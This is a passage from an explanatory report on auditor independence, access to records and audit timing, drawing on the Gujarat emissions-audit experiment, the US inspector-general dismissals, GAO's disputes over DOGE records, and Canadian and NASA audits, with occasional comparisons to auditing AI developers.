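Late in the second year, the technical agency also took unannounced readings at a sample of the plants still under the old system, so that the researchers could check the auditors' reports. In 29 per cent of audits under the old system, auditors reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. On average, auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low.

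Under the reform the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, to roughly six audits in a hundred. Auditors' readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed between half and 70 per cent of the gap. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each one's reports under the two and found the same improvement when the plant did not choose and pay the auditor, so the reform had not simply drawn in more honest people.

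About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers surveyed all the plants and found that those in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot separate the effect of the payment pool from that of the repeat readings. The researchers have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. They may not carry over to AI in particular because auditors can check a chimney's emissions with a second instrument, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring how much a model would help somebody build a weapon.

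### Ways to reduce the bias

Rotation limits how long an auditor may keep one client. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the false passes happened anyway. Rotation ends an auditor's dependence on one client, but the firm still needs the next client, who also wants a good report. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors around the time of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, but it was not adopted. Rotation also loses the knowledge an auditor has gained about a client, which would be a serious loss in AI, where an evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models.

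Accreditation and liability are meant to deter bad audits by penalising the auditor. Gujarat's accreditation rules required audit teams to have particular degrees and renew their certificate every two years, and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate, and the regulator could void that auditor's reports for every other plant. These penalties seem to have had little effect while nobody rechecked the readings. Liability has the same weakness, because a lawsuit against an auditor can succeed only if somebody can show that the audit was wrong.

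Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the non-profit board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. They also want safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Without this protection, auditors may soften their reports for fear that the developer will sue. Because complete immunity could make auditors careless, Brundage and colleagues would withdraw the protection from those who fall short of good practice.

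Random assignment and pooled fees address the cause more directly, and Gujarat had lacked both. They require an authority that can make a company accept an auditor it did not choose, which Gujarat had through a court order and a regulator. They also require enough interchangeable auditors. Many firms can sample waste water, but far fewer can examine a frontier model, and those that can have different specialities. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction.

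Pooled funding does not by itself make an auditor independent, because somebody has to control the pool. The US Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it is funded by fees from the institutions it supervises, not by Congress. Its inspector general's office draws on the same funds. In 2026 the agency's director, Bill Pulte, moved to cut that office's budget for the next year by more than 60 per cent, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. The office had been involved in an earlier inquiry into whether officials had improperly obtained the mortgage records of prominent Democrats. Its staff told Congress that they would lose 70 to 80 per cent of their colleagues and have to stop essentially all criminal investigations. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, infers from the sequence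 of events that the cut was retaliation, but whatever the motive, the head of the audited agency had power over its auditor's budget.

### Inspectors general since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email that gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Federal law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed, case-specific reason before removing an inspector general. Congress adopted this rule in 2022, after Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying only that he had lost confidence in them (The Washington Times, 2025).

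Some of the dismissed officials had ongoing work on companies close to the White House. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* reports that the office of Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, began a review in late 2024 of whether SpaceX followed reporting rules meant to protect state secrets. That does not show that Storch was dismissed because of the review, since the President removed 17 people at once from very different agencies. The timing was closer for Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development. Trump dismissed him in February 2025 after his office reported on the possible consequences of dismantling that agency. Martin was NASA's inspector general when that office published its 2021 audit of the Moon programme.

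Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the law, as Government Executive (2025) reported, but she did not reinstate them. To be reinstated, they had to show a harm that money could not repair, and she reasoned that losing a 30-day notice period was not one. If she had reinstated them, the President could have sent Congress the notice and lawfully removed them a month later.

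The judge's reasoning shows that the law gives inspectors general little protection. It can require a President to wait and explain a removal, but it does not give them a secure term. Congress wrote the rule to make removals politically awkward, and a President willing to accept that can still remove any inspector general.

The judge put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, striking down the rule that they could be dismissed only for causes such as neglect of duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar commissions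 have probably lost their protection too, though the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

The ruling does not directly settle the inspectors general's case, because the law covering them requires notice and reasons, not a particular cause. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that in July 2026 the judge told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision on the law without a trial.

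Other courts have begun to apply the June ruling on the President's power to bodies that look more like auditors, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, which mainly investigates accidents and recommends changes. *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge cited the ruling when rejecting a lawsuit by a former board member who said Trump had removed him because he was Black.

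In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned the Comptroller General, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an officer whom it alone can remove. If only Congress could remove the leaders of an American audit body for AI companies, the body could therefore investigate and report, but it would have to leave enforcement to somebody else. If the body could instead write binding rules or take companies to court, the President could probably dismiss its leaders.

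The dismissals have not stopped inspectors general from publishing critical audits. NASA's published the lander audit more than a year later. But *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026, and that in 2025 his administration put a hold on funding for the council through which their offices cooperate. The effect on which audits get started is harder to measure, because an audit that a cautious successor never starts leaves no report.

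### GAO's vacancy and budget

The President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, but Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds listed in law, such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. A joint resolution normally needs the President's signature. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) relays a point from Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at the liberal Center for American Progress, that a party holding both houses and the presidency could remove a Comptroller General well before the 15-year term ended. The long term is therefore a weaker protection against a united government than against a President acting alone.

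Appointment gives the President more influence. Orice Williams Brown has led GAO as acting head since Gene Dodaro retired on 30 December 2025. The vacancy itself is not unusual, since Dodaro was acting head for more than two years before he was confirmed in 2010. The dispute in 2026 is about how the White House chose Eric Ueland and where he works.

By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends to the President at least three candidates for Comptroller General. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handled the nomination, said the commission never met. Dodaro and another former Comptroller General, Dave Walker, wrote that Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chair, had asked for nominees to come straight to the committee. In FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't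 be a White House 'lackey'*, James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, said the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but perhaps not "the entire spirit".

GAO has found a dozen times that the White House budget office, where Ueland is a deputy director, broke the law on withholding money Congress had approved. Peters accused the office of refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits. Its director, Russell Vought, once said GAO "shouldn't exist". Ueland told senators that he disagrees and would not be anybody's "lackey". He said he had avoided reading GAO's findings against the budget office so as not to prejudge them, and promised to take advice on which cases to stay out of.

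None of this shows how Ueland would behave in office, and GAO's career staff would still write the reports. The 540 former GAO employees who objected were concerned about the appearance of independence. They wrote to the committee that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". More than 20 former inspectors general also opposed the nomination, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

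Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is keeping Ueland out of the package of nominees that the Senate plans to confirm in a single vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). The Senate could still vote on Ueland separately. Republicans have until early January to confirm him, before Democrats take control of Congress.

GAO still publishes findings that embarrass the administration. According to FedScoop, GAO reported in November 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit that turned out to be unsuitable for the detention centre the department wanted.

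Funding puts slower pressure on GAO. Its budget has been flat since the 2024 financial year, while pay, health insurance and other costs have risen. For 2027 it asked Congress for $860 million, $48 million (5.9 per cent) more than in 2026. But it expects about $41 million less from other sources, such as reimbursements for some of its audits and special funds for overseeing disaster and pandemic spending. So its total budget would grow by less than 1 per cent.

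Even if Congress granted GAO's full budget request, the agency would have 10.2 per cent fewer posts than at the end of the 2024 financial year. A smaller GAO will probably make committees wait longer or turn down more of their requests, and it will have even less staff time for audits that nobody requested. Brown told senators that better computer systems and AI tools should help a smaller staff to meet the demand.

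## Access: which records auditors can see and compel

No agency can dismiss GAO's head or stop GAO from publishing, but an agency can keep GAO's auditors waiting for records. In September 2026 GAO published an 18-month audit of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation President Trump created in January 2025. The auditors could not determine whether DOGE's staff had protected the government data they could access, because none of the six agencies in the audit supplied all the records GAO needed.

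"Access" can cover documents, people, sites and working systems. On the invented railway, the documents include test logs showing that three lines opened after five weeks. Perhaps only the programme manager can explain why, so the auditors also need to talk to people. A trackside visit would show whether the supplier had installed the equipment described in the logs. With access to the signalling computers, the auditors could look for unrecorded faults. An agency can choose which documents to hand over, and officials can prepare for an interview, but a computer's own record of who signed in and what they did is harder to alter.

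American law gives GAO much more power to obtain documents than other information. Agencies must give it information about their work, but the law lets it sue only to make an agency head produce a record. GAO cannot use such a lawsuit to make an official give an interview, and some officials do decline. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) describes an audit of Senator Tommy Tuberville's 11-month block on senior military promotions during the Biden administration. None of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders would talk to the auditors, who had to rely partly on Pentagon leaders' public statements.

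The access law does not mention buildings or equipment either. Congress's own staff have had trouble seeing equipment. CyberScoop reported that DOGE installed a Starlink satellite internet network at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, but would not let visiting Senate staff see it.

### The demand letter and the 40-day wait

GAO's power to obtain records comes from section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. Agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions", and GAO may inspect their records to get it. The main exception is for some spending that officials may approve without the usual vouchers.

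Auditors begin with ordinary requests. If an agency does not produce a record within "a reasonable time", which the law does not define, the Comptroller General may send the agency's head a demand letter stating GAO's legal authority and its reason for wanting the record. The agency head then has 20 days to reply and must describe what the agency is withholding and why.

If GAO still cannot inspect the record, it may file a report with the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress. After another 20 days it may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can order the agency head to produce the record and can punish disobedience as contempt.

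| Earliest day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | GAO makes ordinary requests and allows a reasonable time for an answer |
| Day 0 | The agency head receives the demand letter |
| Day 20 | The time to reply runs out, and GAO may file its report |
| Day 40 | The time for the White House to block a lawsuit runs out, and GAO may then sue |

The Comptroller General can sue no sooner than 40 calendar days after the agency receives the demand, but can wait longer at every step and need not sue at all. Time that auditors spend on emails and phone calls before the demand does not count towards the 40 days.

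GAO cannot sue for three kinds of records. The first is records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The third is records that the President or the budget director certifies should stay closed, because the government could withhold them from the public under the freedom of information law's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and because releasing them would be likely to impair the government's operations substantially. Neither official may delegate this decision, and the certificate must include a complete explanation. They must issue it within 20 days of GAO's report, the same period that GAO must wait before suing.

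A certificate prevents GAO from suing the agency, but the agency still has a duty to supply the information. GAO can then only try to persuade the agency or ask Congress for help.

GAO must also keep each record as confidential as the head of the agency that supplied it would have to. Its staff face the same legal penalties for leaks as the agency's employees. However, the section does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress, so legislators may still see a sensitive file that an agency gives to GAO.

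The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* (2004) describes a dispute in 2000 that went through nearly every stage short of a lawsuit. A House committee wanted to know how the government approved United Nations peacekeeping operations, and on 9 November GAO sent demand letters to the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff. The State Department refused the demand but negotiated, and gave GAO "reasonable access". The Defense Department came to terms after GAO filed its report, and also provided records. The National Security Council refused, and the budget director certified its records, which ruled out a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the possibility of a suit had given GAO leverage.

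### Records that companies hold

GAO can also subpoena a private company or person, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. But GAO can subpoena only records it already has a right to see, either by law or because the holder agreed. If a company has no government business and no statute opens its files, GAO cannot compel it to hand over records.

Inspectors general have a wider subpoena power, which lets them demand records from outside government that they need for their work, even if the holder never agreed to an audit. The work must concern their own agency's programmes and operations, so NASA's inspector general could not use a subpoena to investigate a company that has nothing to do with NASA.

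GAO's right of access usually comes from a contract. The law that gives Pentagon contract auditors their subpoena power, 10 U.S.C. 3841, also requires most negotiated defence contracts to give GAO access, and a parallel law covers civilian agencies. GAO may examine contractors' and subcontractors' records that directly pertain to the contract, and may interview current employees about the transactions. It therefore has a clearer right to interview a contractor's engineer than to interview the civil servant who supervises the contract. The right to records normally lasts until three years after the final payment, and the company does not have to create records that it would not otherwise keep.

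Auditors have narrower rights over commercial purchases, in which the government buys something also sold to other customers. Under the long-standing standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, GAO can examine directly pertinent records if the government negotiated the contract and it is worth more than a threshold that rose to $350,000 in October 2025. The clause does not mention interviews. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so the wording in any one contract may differ.

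The words "directly pertinent" limit what auditors can see. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), GAO sought Merck's cost records after the government had bought medicines from the company at fixed prices. The Supreme Court allowed GAO to see the direct costs of making the drugs, but not general spending on research, marketing, distribution and administration. Selling to the government therefore does not give GAO access to all of a company's records, and the records it cannot see include most of those on developing the product.

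The Pentagon also uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement law, to pay for prototypes. Congress allowed them partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and the Pentagon has used them with AI companies. In the version of 10 U.S.C. 4022 that took effect in January 2022, an agreement worth more than $5 million must include a clause that lets GAO examine the records of everyone who takes part. There are four limits:

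- The requirement does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year.
- If the company's only government deals in that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO may see only the types of record that those deals opened to the government.
- The head of the contracting office can waive the clause in the public interest, but must send Congress and GAO the reasons before signing.
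- GAO's right ends three years after the final payment.

A start-up with no other government business could sign a $40 million agreement to build a prototype drone without the audit-access clause. If it signed another the next year, that agreement might also be exempt, because the first gave nobody audit access. The exemption makes sense for a small company that has never kept accounts for government auditors, but the law does not limit it to small companies.

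### Walker v. Cheney

GAO sued the executive branch for records for the first time in February 2002. A year earlier, President George W. Bush had set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to write a national energy policy. After reports that outsiders had taken part in its meetings, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked GAO to investigate.

GAO asked Cheney who had attended the meetings, what they were for, how the group chose whom to invite, and for any minutes or notes. Cheney replied that GAO had no authority to investigate the group and that the request would be unconstitutional even if a statute allowed it. GAO sent a demand letter on 18 July 2001. In its report to Congress on 17 August, it dropped its request for the minutes, the notes and the material private participants had presented, but it still wanted names, the dates, subjects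 and places of meetings with outsiders, and the costs.

The Comptroller General, David Walker, sued on 22 February 2002, seven months after the demand letter. On 9 December a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. The judge held that Walker lacked standing, meaning he had not shown a concrete injury of his own that a court could remedy.

The judge demanded strong proof of injury because the case set Congress against the executive. Walker had lost nothing personally and was acting only as an agent of Congress. The judge found the alleged harm to Congress's general oversight too vague and spread equally among all its members. Earlier courts had let a House of Congress or a committee enforce its own demand for information, but here no House or committee had requested or subpoenaed the records. Congress had also not expressly authorised this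 lawsuit, and GAO's general power to sue gave the judge little confidence that "the current Congress" wanted a court to settle such a dispute.

GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. It thought the decision was wrong, but an appeal would be expensive and take years, and it argued that the ruling applied only to the unusual facts of the case. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that the ruling was so limited. If other judges applied the same reasoning to ordinary departments, agencies would have little reason to fear GAO's demand letters. The ruling did not appear to weaken GAO's power over private companies, because a suit against a company does not set one branch of government against another. GAO may therefore have a better chance in court against a defence contractor than against the Defense Department.

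In January 2017 Congress added a paragraph to section 716 that authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records needed for GAO's audits, evaluations and investigations, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also requires courts to treat that permission as in force until Congress repeals it, which answers the judge's doubt about whether the sitting Congress approved of such suits.

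The new paragraph may not resolve the objection that GAO suffers no injury. Standing requires an injury, and Congress cannot remove that constitutional requirement by statute. A judge who thought the missing authorisation was the main problem in *Walker v. Cheney* could now let GAO proceed, but one who thought GAO had suffered no injury could dismiss the next case too. GAO would be in a stronger position if a committee had subpoenaed the same records first. If the Senate confirms Eric Ueland, a current White House budget official, as Comptroller General, he would decide whether GAO sues the administration.

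### The DOGE data audit

DOGE consisted of a central office in the White House and teams inside agencies. The executive order that created it told agency heads to give the central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and computer systems. Many of those systems hold personal details such as Social Security numbers, and members of Congress worried that DOGE's staff could leak or alter this data. In April 2025, for example, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to GAO about reports that DOGE had widespread access to sensitive information at agencies that the committee oversees.

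GAO's *DOGE* (2026) aimed to describe which systems DOGE teams could reach at six agencies, and to evaluate whether the agencies applied their security rules and the teams followed them. The audit ran from March 2025 to September 2026. The table combines GAO's results with the reasons in FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

| Agency | What it told GAO about DOGE's access | What it supplied on security rules | Reason for withholding the rest |
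|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Various levels of access to eight systems | Proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Lawsuits or the nature of the information; undue burden |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access, level not stated | Rules of behaviour signed by five of the six | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
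| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial information | Evidence of background checks on two people, one of them from 2017 | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | Nothing | A ranking member cannot request an audit |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing | Nothing | None given |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Liaisons and contractors had "standard access"; no list of systems | Nothing | None reported |

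The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems between them. GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal data or change it. GAO counts the last two agencies as not responding on access because neither identified any systems.

The consumer bureau and the securities regulator told GAO that they had found no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams. According to MeriTalk's *GAO: Agencies Failed to Provide Full Records on DOGE System Access*, GAO could not check this because neither agency gave it access to the systems that track incidents and users' activity. The statements may be true, but they come from the audited agencies' managers, and the Yellow Book treats such statements as weaker evidence than what auditors observe directly.

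GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the six agencies had the necessary controls. It did not conclude that DOGE had mishandled data at those agencies, so the audit is neither proof of a leak nor a clean result.

GAO's April 2026 report on the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service shows what GAO could find when it had records to work with. The bureau makes most federal payments and had given DOGE's team broad access to three payment systems. GAO identified 14 applicable security controls and checked the bureau's records against them. It found gaps, including one that let a team member handle information insecurely, and made six recommendations. The bureau accepted three and took no position on the rest. By September it had not carried out any of them.

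### The agencies' objections

Education, the consumer bureau and the securities regulator cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. People had sued several agencies over DOGE's access to data, and an agency defending such a case has reason to be careful about what it puts in writing for an outsider. Details of who can enter which system would also help a hacker. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information for cybersecurity audits, including from these agencies, and that it must protect it as strictly as they do. It added that it had long reached agreements with the three agencies over sensitive material. Section 716 has no exception for pending lawsuits, but its confidentiality rule does not bind Congress, so the agencies' lawyers could not be sure where a record would end up.

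The consumer bureau also objected to the amount of work. It called the review a "fishing expedition" and told GAO that its requests showed a basic misunderstanding of how the government manages its staff. The bureau lost nearly 40 per cent of its workforce after January 2025, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026), so its complaint about the burden has some basis. However, GAO had asked for training records and signed agreements that the bureau's own policies require.

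NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency, made the most far-reaching objection. Its general counsel said GAO lacked statutory authority to audit "at the request of a ranking member", the most senior minority-party member of a committee. Ranking members of several House and Senate committees had requested the audit with five other Democrats. If NOAA is right, the minority party can no longer start a GAO audit without the majority's help.

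The wording of the law gives NOAA some support, because section 717 of title 31 obliges GAO to act on a request from a committee, not from a single member. GAO answered that it had "ample statutory authority" both to do the work and to obtain the information. The strongest textual support for GAO's position is its power to start an evaluation without a request, since nothing in section 717 stops the Comptroller General from taking up a question that a ranking member has raised. Section 716 also ties GAO's right to records to its audit duties in general, regardless of who suggested the audit.

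NOAA could respond that the limit on who may request an audit means little if GAO can adopt any member's letter as its own idea. But GAO's practice counts against this argument. Brown told senators in April that GAO routinely works for the chairs or ranking members of more than 90 per cent of standing committees. Waxman and Dingell were also in the minority when they requested the energy audit, but the court in *Walker v. Cheney* dismissed the case before ruling on GAO's authority.

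The dispute may matter less in practice from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Some members who requested the audit will probably become chairs, and their committees could then request or subpoena the records directly. NOAA's argument would help the administration much less, and a lawsuit over the same records would avoid one of the weaknesses of Walker's case.

### Other refusals since 2025

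GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had faced "significant access issues" over the previous 18 months. They named the White House budget office, the Commerce, Education and Housing departments and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative. NOTUS also reports that some agencies refused data they had previously supplied without trouble, and that one agency under close White House control has denied auditors even basic interviews for an audit that began in 2025.

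The problem predates this administration. GAO complained in 2024 that President Biden's Education Department "regularly delayed" information about a failed overhaul of the student aid form, and members of Congress had to intervene. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said in June 2026 that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". But GAO does not count the audits in which agencies refuse its requests, so there is no measure of how much worse the problem has become.

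GAO's leaders have advised staff facing an uncooperative agency to consider narrowing their requests, to track missed deadlines, and to involve supervisors or members of Congress if the agency still does not answer. In one audit of the consumer bureau, auditors gathered what they could from court filings, official notices and press releases. In another, published in December 2026, the bureau would not answer routine questions about the reliability of its consumer complaint database, although the bureau itself had cast doubt on the data. FedScoop reports that GAO tested the data for gaps and obvious errors and judged them good enough to show trends since 2018. GAO could not verify the bureau's claim that many of the complaints were duplicates or fraudulent.

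Missing records can also leave the size of a problem unknown. In August 2026, GAO identified 206 people who had worked for DOGE but obtained training or disclosure records for only 64. FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures* reports that ten agencies answered late or not at all, and that the President's executive office did not respond to the request for records. GAO could not find out whether any of the other 142 people had completed their ethics training.

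### Access in Britain

In the UK, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, a right of access at all reasonable times to the documents he or she reasonably requires for value-for-money examinations. The Comptroller can also require whoever holds a document to provide information and explanations, which gives British auditors a firmer right to question officials than GAO has. The Act covers only documents that the examined body holds or controls. For audits of government accounts, a 2003 order extended access to documents held by contractors and grant recipients.

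The British Act provides for no demand letter or timetable and sets no penalty for an official who refuses. The auditors rely instead on the House of Commons, whose Public Accounts Committee can ask a department's most senior official in public why a record is missing. NOAA's objection could not arise in Britain, because auditors there do not need a request from a member of Parliament.

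## Timing: when an audit arrives and what it can still change

Auditors who obtain every record they ask for can still report too late to affect the programme. Audit lag, the time between the events an audit examines and the publication of its report, varied widely between two 2026 reports. NASA's inspector general published a report on Moon hardware about three months after starting the audit, but the agency had just cancelled the hardware. The Auditor General of Canada published a report eleven years after the purchasing mistake it criticised.

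### Before, during and after a decision

An audit before a decision examines a plan. On the invented railway, auditors could have checked the cost estimate and the test requirements before the ministry signed the signalling contract. An audit during a programme, called a concurrent audit, examines unfinished work. Auditors who visited in the fifth week of testing could have warned that the first line was about to open with less than half its tests done. Only an audit afterwards could have counted the breakdowns and the £4 million in compensation.

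Auditors have better evidence later in a programme, but the ministry has fewer choices left. An early audit relies on forecasts, though the ministry can still change the contract. A late audit can establish what went wrong and help the ministry write a better contract next time. Most programmes involve many decisions, so the same report can come too late for one and early enough to influence another.

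### The parts of audit lag

| Stage | What happens | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A legislator or the audit body takes up a question | Nobody with the power to ask is interested |
| Start | The audit body assigns staff and settles the scope | A backlog or a shortage of staff |
| Fieldwork | Auditors collect and check evidence | Officials withhold records, or the programme changes |
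| Draft | Auditors write up findings and check them against the evidence | Gaps in the evidence send the auditors back for more |
| Comment | The audited body corrects errors and replies | Officials dispute the facts or ask for more time |
| Security review | Officials look for information that must stay secret | The programme involves classified or commercial information |
| Release | The report goes to the legislature and the public | The report has to wait for a publication date |

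A finished audit report can wait months for release. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada delivered its performance audits to the House of Commons in three batches in 2026, on 23 March, 4 May and 29 October. A report that just missed the May date could have waited almost six months. The office can make exceptions, as it did in February 2024 when it delivered a single report on ArriveCAN, a border app.

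Published averages for how long audits take are hard to find. Brown told senators in April that GAO wants to shorten parts of its audits and deliver results faster, but gave no figure for how long an audit takes now. Individual cases give some idea. GAO spent 13 months on its 2026 review of NASA's projects and 18 months on its DOGE audit.

The delay between an event and the audit report on it can be longer than the audit itself, because auditors examine events that happened before they began. According to Shared Services Canada, the department that ran the Canadian government's shared computer systems, an audit of large computer purchases covered April 2018 to the end of August 2020. The Auditor General delivered it on 25 February 2021, when the newest events were six months old and the oldest nearly three years old. In March 2026 the Auditor General's office published figures on unprocessed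 pay transactions from the previous September, again a gap of almost six months. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the model under audit.

### A late audit: Canada's call centres

In 2013 Shared Services Canada began a project to move all the federal government's call centres to one modern telephone system by 2020. IBM won the contract in 2015. The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026) describes what the auditors found wrong with the tender. In the pricing information, the department mistakenly told bidders to leave out part of the cost of storing data. Bidders and internal advisers warned the department more than once, but it left the error in place and changed the storage fees after awarding the contract.

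The upgrade cost $52 million, about three times its budget. (All amounts in the Canadian cases are in Canadian dollars.) In *Federal call centre upgrade hit $52 million on a $16 million budget*, an article for the conservative outlet Rebel News, Gunn Reid reports that the department had reached only 8 of 220 call centres when the work stopped in June 2020.

She also reports that the auditors expect the IBM contract, worth $50 million in 2015, to reach $251 million by 2028. The increase may not be an overrun, because Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes the $50 million as a minimum that the government guaranteed over ten years. The auditors still concluded that the department had not obtained the best value for money.

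The report came out more than six years after the work stopped, but the audit took little of that time. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General of Canada, told MPs in October 2025 that her office had found "many red flags" in the management of the contract, including poor checking of invoices, and that she was now auditing it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Her office had found the problems while examining the tax agency's telephone service. Its report on that service, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), put the contract's value at $190 million by then. Hogan reported on the contract a year later, as promised. If her staff had worked twice as fast, they would have cut only about six months from a lag of eleven years.

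The office had also audited the project while it was running. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Call Centres* (2019) found that five years after planning began, the department was introducing the new system at only 8 of the 221 centres it counted and had no final plan for the other 213. The department had underestimated the cost and the work, and had overlooked the need to upgrade its existing equipment first. The delay also affected other departments, including the one that pays unemployment benefits, which had put off major improvements to its 20-year-old telephone system because it expected to move to the new one.

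Shared Services Canada agreed with the auditors and promised an analysis of the remaining centres by mid-2019. Its president told MPs that seven of the eight centres had moved (transcript, openparliament.ca). A parliamentary committee then made six recommendations, according to the department's *Response to Parliamentary committees and external audits for 2019-20*. The work stopped about a year after the audit. The audit may have contributed to that decision, but the department had already begun to scale back the project in 2017 because of its cost.

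Auditors can arrive in time to catch the most expensive mistake and still miss it because they are examining something else. The 2019 auditors could have exposed the pricing error, but they were checking whether callers could get through and whether the government had a plan to improve the service. They did not examine funding, and the tender was outside their scope.

The 2026 audit can still influence how the government replaces IBM's system. Gunn Reid reports that the government began buying a replacement in October 2024 and plans to switch it on in mid-2028, only months before IBM's system reaches end of life. A new department, Digital Transformation Canada, has taken over the work and agreed to finish before the current contracts run out. The tax agency already had a new contract for a cloud-based system, which the Government of Canada's *Auditor General's Report on Canada Revenue Agency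 Contact Centres* describes as easier to expand at busy times. The auditors were too late to influence the terms of that contract, but their findings on invoices could still affect how officials manage the system.

### A fast one: the cancelled Artemis systems

Between February and April 2026, NASA ordered contractors to stop work on four parts of its Moon programme: a more powerful upper stage for the Moon rocket, an adapter for that version of the rocket, the Mobile Launcher 2 tower, and HALO, the living quarters for a planned station in lunar orbit. The contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion.

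NASA's inspector general began a broad audit of cancelled projects in March and sent NASA a draft interim memorandum on these four on 3 June. NASA replied on 18 June and confirmed in the same letter that the draft contained nothing it needed to keep from the public. The comment period and the security review therefore took 15 days together, and the inspector general published the memorandum six days later, on 24 June.

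The auditors worked quickly partly because they interviewed no NASA officials and made no recommendations. It also helped that they had published four earlier reports on these systems since 2020 and that the contractors already sent NASA monthly cost reports.

The auditors used those monthly reports to project what each system would have cost if work had continued. They took the contractor's past estimates of the final cost and applied exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that gives recent changes more weight than older ones. Boeing expected the upper stage to cost $2.9 billion, but the auditors projected $3.7 billion. For HALO they had only about a year and a half of reports, so they forecast a completion date of July 2031 but no final cost.

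Working quickly weakened the auditors' evidence. They did not test the contractors' schedule files, and they lacked 28 of the 104 monthly cost reports for the adapter. Their projections can also change a lot in a short time. In 2024 they warned that the launch tower's contract could reach $2.5 billion, with delivery in August 2027. By 2026, after the builder's performance improved, they projected $2 billion and delivery in December 2026.

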